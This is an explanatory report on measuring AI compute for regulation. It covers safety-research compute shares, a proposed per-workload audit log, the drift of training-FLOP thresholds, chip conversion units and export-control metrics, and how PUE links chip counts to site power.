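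In the week of July 13–20, 2026, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. For AI-led research and development, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative, according to a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Work that improves both safety and capabilities doesn't count as safety research, and compute for safety classifiers, which screen for misuse, is left out of the calculation altogether. The company notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure overall effort.

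These are all choices about the boundary, and different choices could have produced quite different percentages for the same week. The shares are of all research compute over a single week, so a large training run that started or ended in July would change them. They also can't be converted into chip-hours or FLOP without knowing total research compute.

Park (2026) explains in a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, that for outsiders to check a company's figures, the company would have to publish its category definitions with the results and rerun the automatic classifier, which sorts jobs into safety and other research, on a random sample of the work. Rerunning the classifier would show whether it gives the same answer twice, but not whether the definitions are good. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations assess the definitions, with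 about as much access as its own risk assessment teams.

#### A log of every workload

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose something much more thorough. Their aim is to let outsiders verify a slowdown in which companies move compute from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers. Each company would keep a database of all the compute it uses, with an entry for every workload. The entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Further details depend on the type of workload:

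- For research and development, the log identifies the code and datasets, and links to any other jobs that this one started.
- For answering customers, it names the model, counts the tokens and notes whether the output will be used in training. It includes the text of the conversation unless the customer has an agreement that the company won't keep it.
- For the company's own use of its models, it also links to any research jobs that the model launched.
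- For monitoring, it links to the workload that the monitor was watching.

The company then converts the chip-hours of different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and uses AI and human reviewers to classify the work. Dean and Larsen put a workload under capabilities if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. Anthropic treats such dual-purpose work the same way when it calculates its safety share. Finally, the company estimates idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks that aren't yet in use.

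In one invented example of a company that isn't slowing down, capabilities research takes 64% of compute and serving customers 19%, with another 2% for customer conversations that the company later trains on. Non-capabilities research takes 4%, safeguard classifiers 4%, and idle chips 7%. Non-capabilities research is therefore 4% of all compute and about 6% of research compute. If safeguard classifiers are counted as both safety and research compute, the safety share of research compute rises to 11%. A company could truthfully publish any of these three figures as the share of its compute that goes to safety, depending on what it counts.

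Every two weeks or so, the company would publish its allocation, its conversion ratios, an estimate of the error and short descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, picked at random in proportion to their compute. This sampling is a good test for large errors. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities category belonged elsewhere, 30 independent picks would include at least one misfiled project about 96% of the time, compared with about 45% if only a fiftieth did. Someone would still have to recognize the misfiled project from its description.

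An outside auditor would then check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies are under pressure to get around it, but that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. Whether that is precise enough depends on what the 6% refers to. If it is 6% of a company's total compute, the audit could easily confirm a drop in capabilities research from 66% to 20%, the change in their main example, but not a rise in non-capabilities research from 4% to 8%.

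The figure rests on an argument about a design, not an audit of a working company, so it is weaker evidence than, say, a measured error in a server's power draw. Dean and Larsen also acknowledge that the definition of capabilities work has many edge cases. They want the disclosure to go through a channel with penalties for false statements, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and then moving to financial filings or direct regulation.

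Giving an auditor access doesn't guarantee that the public sees the evidence. In November 2026 the evaluation organization METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had given it a high level of access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing. This arrangement would probably be good enough for a threshold, since the regulator mainly needs to know whether a company is above it. Dean and Larsen's scheme needs more openness because outsiders would want to see the conversion ratios and project descriptions.

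A log like this would also be useful for ordinary training thresholds. It records the number of chips and the running time, the first two terms of the hardware-based formula, and shows which runs belong to which model. The missing term is utilization, because chip-hours don't measure how hard the chips work.

### What an exact count is worth

Even if every developer counted perfectly, the total would measure the compute used to train a model, while the regulator cares about what the model can do. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy. It set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with about a billion parameters, but its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The example with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, falls below the threshold, and the one with the fewest, 600 million, is above it.

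Evidence from the frontier is less favorable to thresholds. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken under 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, and that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. The total includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a social media clarification that backslashN (2026) describes on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. That makes the overestimates more surprising, since most outside estimates cover only pre-training and should, if anything, be too low.

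One of those outside estimators, Vladimir Nesov, explained his mistake in a reply to the same post. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming FP8 and about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. He now thinks 25,000 H100s' worth is more likely. In his revised guess, Anthropic trained in BF16, a 16-bit format, on fewer tokens per parameter, and the models have about 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion. A developer can look up these terms of the two formulas, which outsiders have to guess. Nesov also notes that the precision behind Anthropic's own figure is unknown.

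An earlier correction appeared in March 2025, when Willison (2025) posted a note from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted about an article. The company had told the writer that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wouldn't count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though future models would be much bigger. More than a year later, most of Anthropic's new models were still below 10^26 FLOP.

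#### How fast the proxy drifts

The law journal article gives an older estimate of algorithmic progress, a doubling of efficiency every nine months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^25 in about 15 months, compared with two and a half years at the older rate.

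A 30% error in the count is equivalent to less than two months of algorithmic progress at the sixfold rate, and three to four months at the older rate. If a threshold stays fixed for two years, the drift is far larger than any plausible counting error. This supports the critics' argument that more exact accounting would do little for a threshold that nobody updates.

Some careful counting is still worthwhile, because the rules on what to include can change a total by much more than 30%. The Commission lets developers leave exploratory research out of a model's total. Yet better algorithms come from experiments that use a great deal of compute, which Kaplan still calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The exclusion is sensible for a rule about one model, since nobody could divide the compute used for a discovery among all the models that use it later. But it means that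 a model's total excludes the compute behind much of its improvement. Dean and Larsen's log would include that compute under capabilities research. On this point, chip-hours by purpose are a better measure than FLOP per model, even though they are harder to define.

#### Compute that answers questions

The count also misses most of the compute that a model uses after training. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that governments were writing rules on the assumption that larger pre-training runs would bring better models. Developers were by then turning to inference-time reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Caputo also cited growing evidence that gains from pre-training were stalling. By at least one measure they haven't stalled, since the pre-training results that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 kept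 improving. His point about inference holds up better, and Ansari makes much the same objection.

The EU's method counts a forward pass that produces private training data but not an identical one that answers a customer. Read literally, the rule would also count the inference behind a customer's conversation if the developer later trained on it. Only the developer's records can distinguish these cases, so Dean and Larsen's log has a column for whether an output feeds into training.

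Erben and colleagues regard the difficulty of separating training a model from running it (inference) as one of the main challenges for compute thresholds. Most gains used to come from a distinct pre-training phase. Reasoning at the time of use, synthetic data from other models and self-play (a model learning from its own attempts) now make the two harder to separate. Counting all inference wouldn't solve the problem, because a popular weak model would soon have a larger total than a powerful one that few people use. A threshold might instead count the compute available for a single task, but none of the laws in force does so.

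#### Whether a first filter still works

Supporters of thresholds answer most of these objections by saying that a threshold only has to act as a first filter. Erben and colleagues, who include Lennart Heim, one of the best-known proponents of this argument, recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than to track a fixed level of capability. That answers the drift objection, provided the regulator moves the threshold regularly.

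The disclosure about Claude shows that a threshold of 10^26 operations missed some models that advanced the frontier, which a filter for the most advanced models should catch. California's law still covers Anthropic if any of its models passes the threshold. Nesov thinks the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have done so, and nothing in Kaplan's statement rules it out. But duties that apply to each covered model would not apply to the others, however capable they are. Even a perfect count of operations would have left these models out.

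The EU's 10^25 threshold is better at catching frontier models because it is ten times lower than 10^26. Anthropic's models "in many cases" used considerably less than 10^26, according to a passage backslashN quotes, but they would fall below the EU's threshold only if they used less than a tenth of that amount. The lower threshold also catches models that are no longer near the frontier, whose developers must notify the Commission and, if they disagree, argue that their model shouldn't count. The Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because the Commission can correct errors in both directions, the weakness of compute as a proxy matters much less.

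The consequences for treaties could be more serious. backslashN argues that the disclosure is bad news for proposed agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since training a strong model may take fewer chips than the agreements' designers expected. Nesov answers that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, which may still be a lot. Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would not be covered by the 10^27 bans proposed by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues, but those trained with more than 10^25 would still need a license under both proposals.

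One alternative is to measure the model directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace themselves by limits based partly on pre-training loss, a model's error in predicting text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it doesn't drift the way a FLOP threshold does. However, it doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds, and Kaplan lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Developers can also forecast loss but can't know it until they have trained the model. The best reason to count training compute is still that developers have to plan and pay for it before training.

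## How different chips are converted into one unit

Different chips rarely do the same amount of computing in an hour. Large developers run several generations of NVIDIA chips alongside chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, so a log of chip-hours like the one Dean and Larsen propose is of little use until someone converts the hours into one unit. Researchers mostly use the H100-equivalent, US export officials use TPP, and traders and cloud companies have their own units. A chip can count for twice or half as much depending on the unit used.

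### From a datasheet to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI converts chips in three steps:

1. Take the chip's maximum speed in an 8-bit format from the manufacturer's datasheet.
2. Halve it if the figure assumes sparsity.
3. Multiply by the number of chips and divide by 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is the FP8 speed of one H100 without sparsity.

NVIDIA sells the B200, the H100's successor, in a rack-sized server called the GB200 NVL72. NVIDIA lists 720 × 10^15 FLOP/s at FP8 for the server's 72 chips, which is 10 × 10^15 per chip, or 5 × 10^15 without sparsity. Dividing by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15 gives about 2.53, so 50,000 B200s are about 126,000 H100-equivalents.

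Epoch AI chose an 8-bit format because it believes most frontier training runs use one. Inference more often uses 4-bit numbers, which the B200 processes twice as fast as 8-bit numbers, while the H100 has no matching mode. Someone measuring inference capacity could reasonably count the same 50,000 chips as about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

The division is the reliable part of the method, but Epoch AI usually doesn't know which chips a site holds. It infers them from estimates of which company owned which chips, assuming a three-month gap between sale and installation. If it guesses the wrong chips, the total will be wrong too.

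The choice of the H100 as the reference chip doesn't affect comparisons, because switching to another chip changes every total by the same factor. The number format matters more, because changing it alters the ratios between chips. According to the think tank IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips from the H100's generation, Hopper, though the newer Blackwell generation already supplied nearly twice as much installed compute. Analysts can pick another reference chip when the H100s retire.

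### TPP and the effect of precision

US export rules define total processing performance as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The rule scores a chip as 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the number format. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second. Each of these is a multiplication and an addition, so 2 × MacTOPS is the chip's speed in trillions of FLOP/s. An H100 runs at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, an 8-bit format, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The rule uses speeds without sparsity, and if different formats give different scores, the highest one counts.

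The table compares three chips using their manufacturers' figures without sparsity. Speeds are in trillions of FLOP/s, with the ratio to the H100 in brackets.

| Chip | FP8 | FP16 | FP32 | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 1,979 (1.0) | 989 (1.0) | 67 (1.0) | 15,800 (1.0) |
| AMD MI300X | 2,615 (1.3) | 1,307 (1.3) | 163 (2.4) | 20,900 (1.3) |
| NVIDIA B200 | 5,000 (2.5) | 2,500 (2.5) | 80 (1.2) | 40,000 (2.5) |

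The B200 is almost twice as fast as the MI300X at FP8 and FP16 but only half as fast at FP32, the format in which China's official statistics count computing capacity. NVIDIA put most of its improvements into circuits for shorter formats, while AMD kept more FP32 speed for scientific work. AMD's MI300A shows the same pattern more clearly. EvoKernel (2026), an unofficial dataset of 39 accelerators, lists the MI300A at 1,962 trillion FLOP/s at FP8 and 981 trillion at BF16, both within 1% of the H100, but AMD's FP32 figure for it is 1.8 times the H100's.

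For most current AI chips, TPP and H100-equivalents give the same ratios, because the chips' speed doubles each time the number format halves in length. The two measures give different ratios for chips that don't run faster with shorter formats. AMD's older MI250X runs at 383 trillion operations per second in both 8-bit and 16-bit formats. It counts as 0.19 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's method, but its TPP is 0.39 times the H100's.

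### Traps in datasheets

Forgetting to remove sparsity doubles a chip's calculated speed. If this happens for every chip, the factor of two cancels out in comparisons, but if only some of the figures include sparsity, the comparison is wrong. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* that NVIDIA's rated speeds usually include sparsity and many Chinese chips don't support it, so copying both from their datasheets makes the NVIDIA chips look twice as fast as they should. AMD halves NVIDIA's figures in its own marketing for this reason. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and halve a figure that never included sparsity.

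Misreading product names causes errors of the same size. A GB200 is a superchip containing two B200 chips and an ordinary processor, and a GB200 NVL72 contains 36 superchips, or 72 B200 chips. Epoch AI finds that reports of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200 chips. A reader who counted them as superchips would get 253,000 H100-equivalents instead of 126,000, and one who also used performance figures that assume sparsity would get 505,000.

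Even a chip's full model name may not be enough to determine its speed. The B200 runs about 10% slower in NVIDIA's eight-chip servers than in the GB200 NVL72. The Chinese company Hygon sells a K100 rated at 24.5 trillion FLOP/s at FP16 and a K100-AI rated at 192 trillion. Huawei publishes no specifications for its Ascend 910B. Outside estimates of its FP16 speed, based on taking the chip apart, range from about 376 to 400 trillion FLOP/s.

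Third-party tables add further mistakes. Li and colleagues found that major websites list 81.72 trillion FLOP/s at FP16 for AMD's MI308X, whereas AMD's specification gives 233 trillion. The lower figure is the speed of the chip's general-purpose circuits, not the matrix circuits that AI uses. Even good tables can mislead anyone who sorts them by speed, because the speeds may be for different number formats. Reuther's *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers* lists one card at 86,000 billion 8-bit integer operations per second and another chip at 2,050 billion FP32 operations per second.

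### Three export-control measures

Export limits based on computing speed are much older than AI chips. From the early 1990s the US rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The formula combined integer and floating-point performance at several number lengths, then added up the results for all the processors, with discounts for how they were connected. Ordinary computers soon reached the limits. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as the first personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon. The government kept raising the limits, but critics argued that the formula itself was a poor measure of modern machines, especially clusters built from many ordinary processors.

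The Commerce Department switched to adjusted peak performance (APP) in 2006. APP counts only floating-point arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies each processor's peak speed by 0.9 if the processor handles whole lists of numbers at once and by 0.3 if it doesn't, then adds the results. APP was simpler than CTP and suited the concern of the time, supercomputers that simulate weapons.

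64-bit speed matters very little for AI, so a manufacturer could leave out the 64-bit circuits and score close to zero on APP without losing anything AI developers care about. In October 2022 the department therefore set a limit for AI chips based on speed times bit length, the measure it later named TPP. APP still applies to general-purpose computers.

The 2022 limit of 4,800 was just below the 4,992 scored by NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor. It applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded with the A800, which had the same computing speed as the A100 but slower links. In 2023 the department dropped the link test and added a test for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, so that companies couldn't get around the limit by selling many small chips.

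NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below the new rule's threshold of 2,400. It had about 15% of the H100's FP16 speed but faster memory. AMD made a similar chip, the MI308X, with the memory, links and power of the MI300X but 18% of its FP16 speed. The government began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025, citing the bandwidth of its memory and links.

A January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of sales to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The MI300X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of about 5,300 GB/s.

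### Units for buying and selling

Companies that trade computing have a simpler problem than regulators, because they only need a unit that buyer and seller both accept. In May 2026 the exchange operator CME Group and the data company Silicon Data announced futures contracts, which let companies fix the price of future computing. The contracts are based on a standardized compute unit (SCU), equal to one H100 chip running at 16-bit precision (FP16) for an hour. Fixed coefficients would convert hours on other chips into H100-hours.

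By August, the contracts no longer converted between chips. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes one contract for the H100 and another for the B200, each covering 730 GPU-hours, or about one chip running for a month. Each contract follows its own index of rental prices. A rival plan from Nodal Exchange also uses rental indices for named chip generations. Because the contracts are separate, traders don't have to agree on how many H100s a B200 is worth.

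Trading in GPU futures has not started. Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that approval would come too late for the planned October launch. In November the CFTC extended its review by at least 60 days, which pushes trading into 2027 at the earliest. According to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), officials worry that rental prices are opaque and that a few large suppliers could manipulate them. A futures contract based on a price index avoids having to convert different chips into one unit, but the index needs reliable price data.

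China has a unit called "one degree of compute", named after the everyday Chinese word for a kilowatt-hour. The company DataCanvas defines it as 312 trillion FLOP/s at FP16 for one hour and bills customers with it. That equals one hour on an A100 at its rated speed, so an hour on an H100 is about 3.2 degrees. Because the unit uses rated speed, customers pay for the same number of degrees for an hour on a given chip, however efficiently their programs run.

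Units with the same or similar names can have different definitions. Li and colleagues count at least five different units called SCU. One of them gives half its weight to the AI chip's speed and splits the rest among memory size, memory bandwidth and the speed of the ordinary processors. The similarly named NCU is 20 kilowatt-hours of certified computing, so one NCU represents more arithmetic as chips become more efficient.

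### A company's attempt to measure delivered speed

In October 2026, Li and colleagues at KunlunMeta, a Shanghai company that sells computing from a network called D-PIN, proposed another unit. It scores a chip relative to the H100 using five datasheet figures, weighted 35% for FP16 speed, 25% for memory bandwidth, 20% for memory size, 15% for the bandwidth of links between chips and 5% for energy efficiency. The company then reduces a server's score for slow links, overheating, faults and chips already in use, to estimate what the server can deliver at that moment.

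They compared the scores they calculated from datasheets with the company's published scores, which are based on its own benchmarks. A positive gap means the datasheet score is higher.

| Chip | FP16 speed alone | Datasheet score | Calibrated score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.14 | +10.5% |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.89 | +74.2% |
| Ascend 910B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.74 | −31.1% |
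| Muxi C500 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.68 | −30.9% |

By FP16 speed alone, an MI300X counts as about 3.5 Ascend 910Bs, but only 1.2 by the calibrated scores. If the calibrated scores are right, no single correction factor could fix the datasheet figures, because they overstate some chips and understate others.

But the study doesn't show whether they are right, and outsiders can't repeat the calculation because the company hasn't published the benchmarks. Li and colleagues argue that the gap for the MI300X must come from calibration, since AMD confirms the datasheet inputs, and they take this as evidence that calibration is necessary. But a bad calibration would produce the same gap. The size of the gap also depends on the five weights, which come from industry experience, not measurement. If FP16 speed alone were the datasheet score, the gap would be +49% for the MI300X and −49% for the Ascend 910B.

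The company also has a commercial interest in the results, since it bills customers in this unit. Six of the ten servers in its test installation use Chinese chips, and calibration raises the value of both Chinese chips in the table. Li and colleagues do not explain why each gap is positive or negative.

The ten servers are weaker evidence than they seem. Each holds eight chips. Four servers have Ascend 910Bs, two have C500s, two have H20s, one has MI300Xs and one has MI308Xs. The company has no calibrated scores for the H20 or the MI308X, so it used datasheet scores for those three servers, which make up a third of the installation's 59.5 units. As a result, the MI308X server scores higher than the MI300X server (8.50 against 6.76), although the two chips have the same memory and the MI308X has less than a fifth of the MI300X's FP16 speed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that mixing the two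 methods caused this. The study doesn't show that the calibrated scores came from these servers, and one of the calibrated chips, the H200, isn't in any of them.

The study shows that the choice of conversion method can change the relative value of two chips by a factor of nearly three, but it isn't a sound basis for concluding that an MI300X is worth less than an H100.

### What peak speed leaves out

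The case for counting more than speed doesn't depend on D-PIN. A chip can only do arithmetic on data that has reached it, and engineers describe the limit with what they call the roofline model:

Attainable speed = the lower of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of arithmetic operations a program does for each byte it reads from memory. For a model that stores its parameters at FP16 and processes 40 requests at once, this number is very roughly 40. The table applies the formula to that case, with speeds in trillions of FLOP/s.

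| Chip | TPP | Peak FP16 speed | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Attainable speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 989 | 3,350 | 134 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 148 | 4,000 | 148 |
| MI300X | 20,900 | 1,307 | 5,300 | 212 |
| MI308X | 3,730 | 233 | 5,300 | 212 |

On this job the H20 is slightly faster than the H100, which has almost seven times its TPP, and the two AMD chips are equally fast. At 400 operations per byte, a ratio closer to that of training, the H100 would reach its full speed, while the H20 would still be limited to 148 trillion operations per second. A chip's usefulness therefore depends on the job, and limiting TPP restricted Chinese training more effectively than Chinese inference.

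Links between chips matter in a similar way. On an eight-H100 server, Li and colleagues measured data transfers at 40% of the links' theoretical speed for 1-megabyte messages and 93% for 2-gigabyte ones. The Muxi C500 can link directly to at most three others, so D-PIN's scale gives only a range for a server with eight of them, from 2.58 to 5.17 H100s.

Chips run slower still in actual use. Meta reported reaching 38–43% of peak speed when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, and less well-tuned programs may reach only 10–20%.

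New designs may make the extra measures harder to apply. Groq's inference chips keep the model in on-chip memory, where data moves at about 150,000 GB/s. The January 2026 rule measures bandwidth to separate memory chips, which Groq's chips don't have, so a limit of 6,500 GB/s doesn't restrict them.

### Why a rule might still use a crude number

Peak speed is easier to calculate and check than delivered speed. An official can calculate TPP from a datasheet in a minute, and the regulated company will get the same answer. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an older review of these metrics, found many problems with them but still concluded that compute was easier to quantify than the other inputs to AI, such as talent and data. Li and colleagues list recomputability among the requirements for a good unit because regulators and auditors can't verify a figure that outsiders can't recalculate, but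 their own calibrated scores don't meet this requirement.

When the US still required reports on clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s, a company with a cluster of 40,000 MI300X chips would have had to report it, because its peak speed at FP8 is 1.05 × 10^20 FLOP/s. On D-PIN's calibrated scale, the same chips are equivalent to 35,600 H100s, well below the 50,500 H100s needed to reach the threshold. If the rule had allowed calibrated scores, the company could have avoided reporting by using a private benchmark that no one else could check.

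Utilization would be an even worse basis for a cluster threshold because it changes with how the chips are run. An owner could fall below the threshold by running them inefficiently, then exceed it later without buying anything. Peak speed overstates what a cluster does, but the cluster can't exceed it in the same number format. A threshold based on peak speed will cover some clusters that don't matter, which is a smaller problem for a reporting rule than missing some that do.

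Another problem with weighted scores such as D-PIN's, familiar to economists from price indexes, is that someone has to choose the weights. The D-PIN formula scores the H20 at 0.75 and the Ascend 910B at 0.51 because the H20 has better memory and links, even though the 910B has 2.5 times its FP16 speed. A regulator who set those weights would be deciding which company's chips to restrict, and every company would lobby to change the weights.

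Manufacturers can design chips around crude numerical limits, as they did with the A800, H20 and MI308X. Separate limits on speed and memory, as in the January 2026 rule, seem better than a single weighted score because each figure stays easy to check and a manufacturer can't offset an excess in one by cutting the other.

Regulators can also collect the number of chips of each exact model, along with the converted total and the ratios used to calculate it. They could then redo the conversion whenever a better unit became available, without asking every company to report again.

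## How chips turn into megawatts, and what is wrong with PUE

An official who knows how many chips of each model a company owns can estimate how much power they need, and one who knows only a site's power can estimate how many chips it could run. The first estimate starts with the chip and moves up to the server, the rest of the IT equipment, and then the whole site. The second follows the same steps in reverse.

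### From a chip's rating to a site's

The chain starts with the maximum power on the chip's datasheet, which is 700 watts for an H100. Epoch AI gets from there to the whole site in steps:

Facility power = number of chips × chip power × server overhead × IT overhead × peak PUE

Server overhead is the server's maximum power divided by the combined maximum power of its AI chips. For NVIDIA's eight-chip H100 server, that is 10.2 kW ÷ 5.6 kW, or 1.82. IT overhead accounts for equipment outside the AI servers, such as the switches that connect them. Epoch AI uses 1.14 for every type of chip, based on NVIDIA's reference design for the GB200 NVL72 and advice from experts. Peak PUE accounts for cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's default is 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

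The table follows 100,000 H100s through the chain.

| What the figure covers | Multiplier | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips alone | None | 70 MW |
| Servers | 1.82 | 128 MW |
| All IT equipment | 1.14 | 145 MW |
| Whole site, hyperscaler | 1.2 | 174 MW |
| Whole site, other operators | 1.4 | 203 MW |

Servers differ in how much power they use beyond what their chips draw. For the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, Epoch AI uses a single factor of 1.74 for server and IT overhead, taken from the liquid-cooled GB200 NVL72. The equivalent factor for the older, fan-cooled H100 server is 2.08. If Google's servers had overhead like the H100 server's, Epoch AI would be overestimating the number of chips at Google's sites by about 19%.

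Epoch AI has also estimated that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW. It multiplied the chips' power ratings by 2.5 to cover everything else on a site. That multiplier is close to 2.44, the product of 1.74 and 1.4, but the agreement is weak evidence for either figure because both come from Epoch AI.

### Two ratios called PUE

Power usage effectiveness compares energy used over a year, while peak PUE compares capacities:

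PUE = total energy used by the site ÷ energy used by its IT equipment

Peak PUE = facility power capacity ÷ IT power capacity

Either ratio would be 1.0 at a site with no cooling and no losses.

A company with 1 GW of facility power has 833 MW of IT load at a peak PUE of 1.2, but only 714 MW at 1.4. The 119 MW difference would power about 82,000 H100s, more than the 50,500 that would have made a cluster reportable under the revoked US order, based on their FP8 performance. An official who has to guess the peak PUE of a gigawatt site could therefore miscount its chips by more than a reportable cluster.

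Published PUE figures are nearly always annual averages. Epoch AI expects peak PUE to be slightly higher, because cooling uses the most power on hot days, so using an average for this conversion would probably overstate IT load. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025. Dividing 1 GW by 1.09 gives 917 MW of IT load, 10% more than Epoch AI's default for hyperscalers would give. Epoch AI supports its PUE assumption of 1.4 partly with an annual average of 1.44 for sites of at least 30 MW. If peak PUE is higher than the average, 1.4 would be too low for those sites, though new AI data centers are probably more efficient than the older ones in that average.

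Epoch AI doesn't need the default PUE where it has better evidence. It estimates that each building at Abilene has 147 MW of facility power and 103 MW of IT power, a peak PUE of 1.43. For all 96 sites it covered in December 2026, the totals are 19.6 GW and 15.1 GW, a ratio of 1.30.

The best-known source for average PUE is an annual survey by the Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centers. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.52, down from 2.50 in 2007 and 1.65 in 2014. Operators made the easy improvements early, such as running rooms warmer and keeping hot and cold air apart. Since then, most of the progress has come from new buildings. Almost a quarter of respondents work in a data center with a PUE below 1.3.

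The 1.52 average gives a small server room the same weight as a huge campus. When Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gave larger facilities more weight, the average from the same survey fell to 1.36. The weighted figure is the right one for estimating the IT share of a country's data center electricity. For 100 terawatt-hours of total use, it gives 74 terawatt-hours for IT equipment, compared with 66 using the unweighted average.

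### Where the meter is

PUE depends on where the operator measures IT energy. On its way to a rack, power usually passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which uses batteries to cover short outages, and then a power distribution unit (PDU), which splits it among racks. Both lose some energy. Any loss after the meter counts as IT energy and makes the PUE look lower. *TUE, a new energy-efficiency metric applied at ORNL's Jaguar* (Patterson, Poole and colleagues, 2013) describes a scheme that rates measuring at the UPS output as good, at the PDU output as better and at the IT equipment itself as best.

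Suppose a site steadily draws 130 MW, of which 100 MW reaches the IT equipment. Of the rest, 2 MW is lost between the UPS and the PDU, and 2 MW between the PDU and the equipment. The site's PUE is 1.25 if IT power is metered at the UPS, 1.27 at the PDU and 1.30 at the equipment, so the least precise metering point makes the site look most efficient.

The meter's position could change a site's official grade. In September 2026 the European Commission adopted a rating scheme that will grade data centers from A to G on PUE. The draft scales in its *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026) give an A for a PUE of up to 1.15, a B up to 1.25, a C up to 1.35, a D up to 1.5, an E up to 1.7 and an F up to 1.9. The site above would get a B with its meter at the UPS and a C with its meter anywhere else.

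A rule can deal with this by fixing the position of the meter, as the Commission's drafts did, though the wording can still be open to interpretation. The July 2026 version moved the measurement of IT energy from the PDU to the rack, according to *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters. Linklaters expects this to improve (lower) PUE values. That makes sense if the old meter was on the power strips inside the rack, because the new one would also count losses in the strips as IT energy. If the PDU is instead a cabinet upstream of the racks, the change would raise PUE, because moving the meter closer to the servers excludes more losses from IT energy.

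### Climate, season and load

A data center in a cold place can cool its servers with outside air for most of the year, so it has a lower PUE than an identical one in a hot place. The technology industry made this its main complaint about the EU scheme. In the press release *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026), the trade association CCIA Europe objects that sites in Finland and southern Spain face the same criteria. A document accompanying each label explains how climate affects PUE but doesn't change the grade.

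Uptime Institute's data partly support the complaint. Dietrich and Donnellan (2025), in *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size*, found that 27% of surveyed data centers in Latin America and 27% in the Middle East and Africa had a PUE below 1.5, compared with 50–55% in Europe, North America and Asia-Pacific outside China, and 78% in China. They attribute the gap partly to heat, but also to simpler cooling systems and a shortage of skilled staff, and a survey like this can't separate the causes. Some sites in the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific have a PUE below 1.3, so a low PUE is harder to reach in a hot climate but still possible.

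Whether a rule should correct for climate depends on its purpose. A correction would help an investor who wants to know how well an operator runs its cooling, but it would mislead a grid planner, who has to account for the extra electricity that a site in southern Spain uses.

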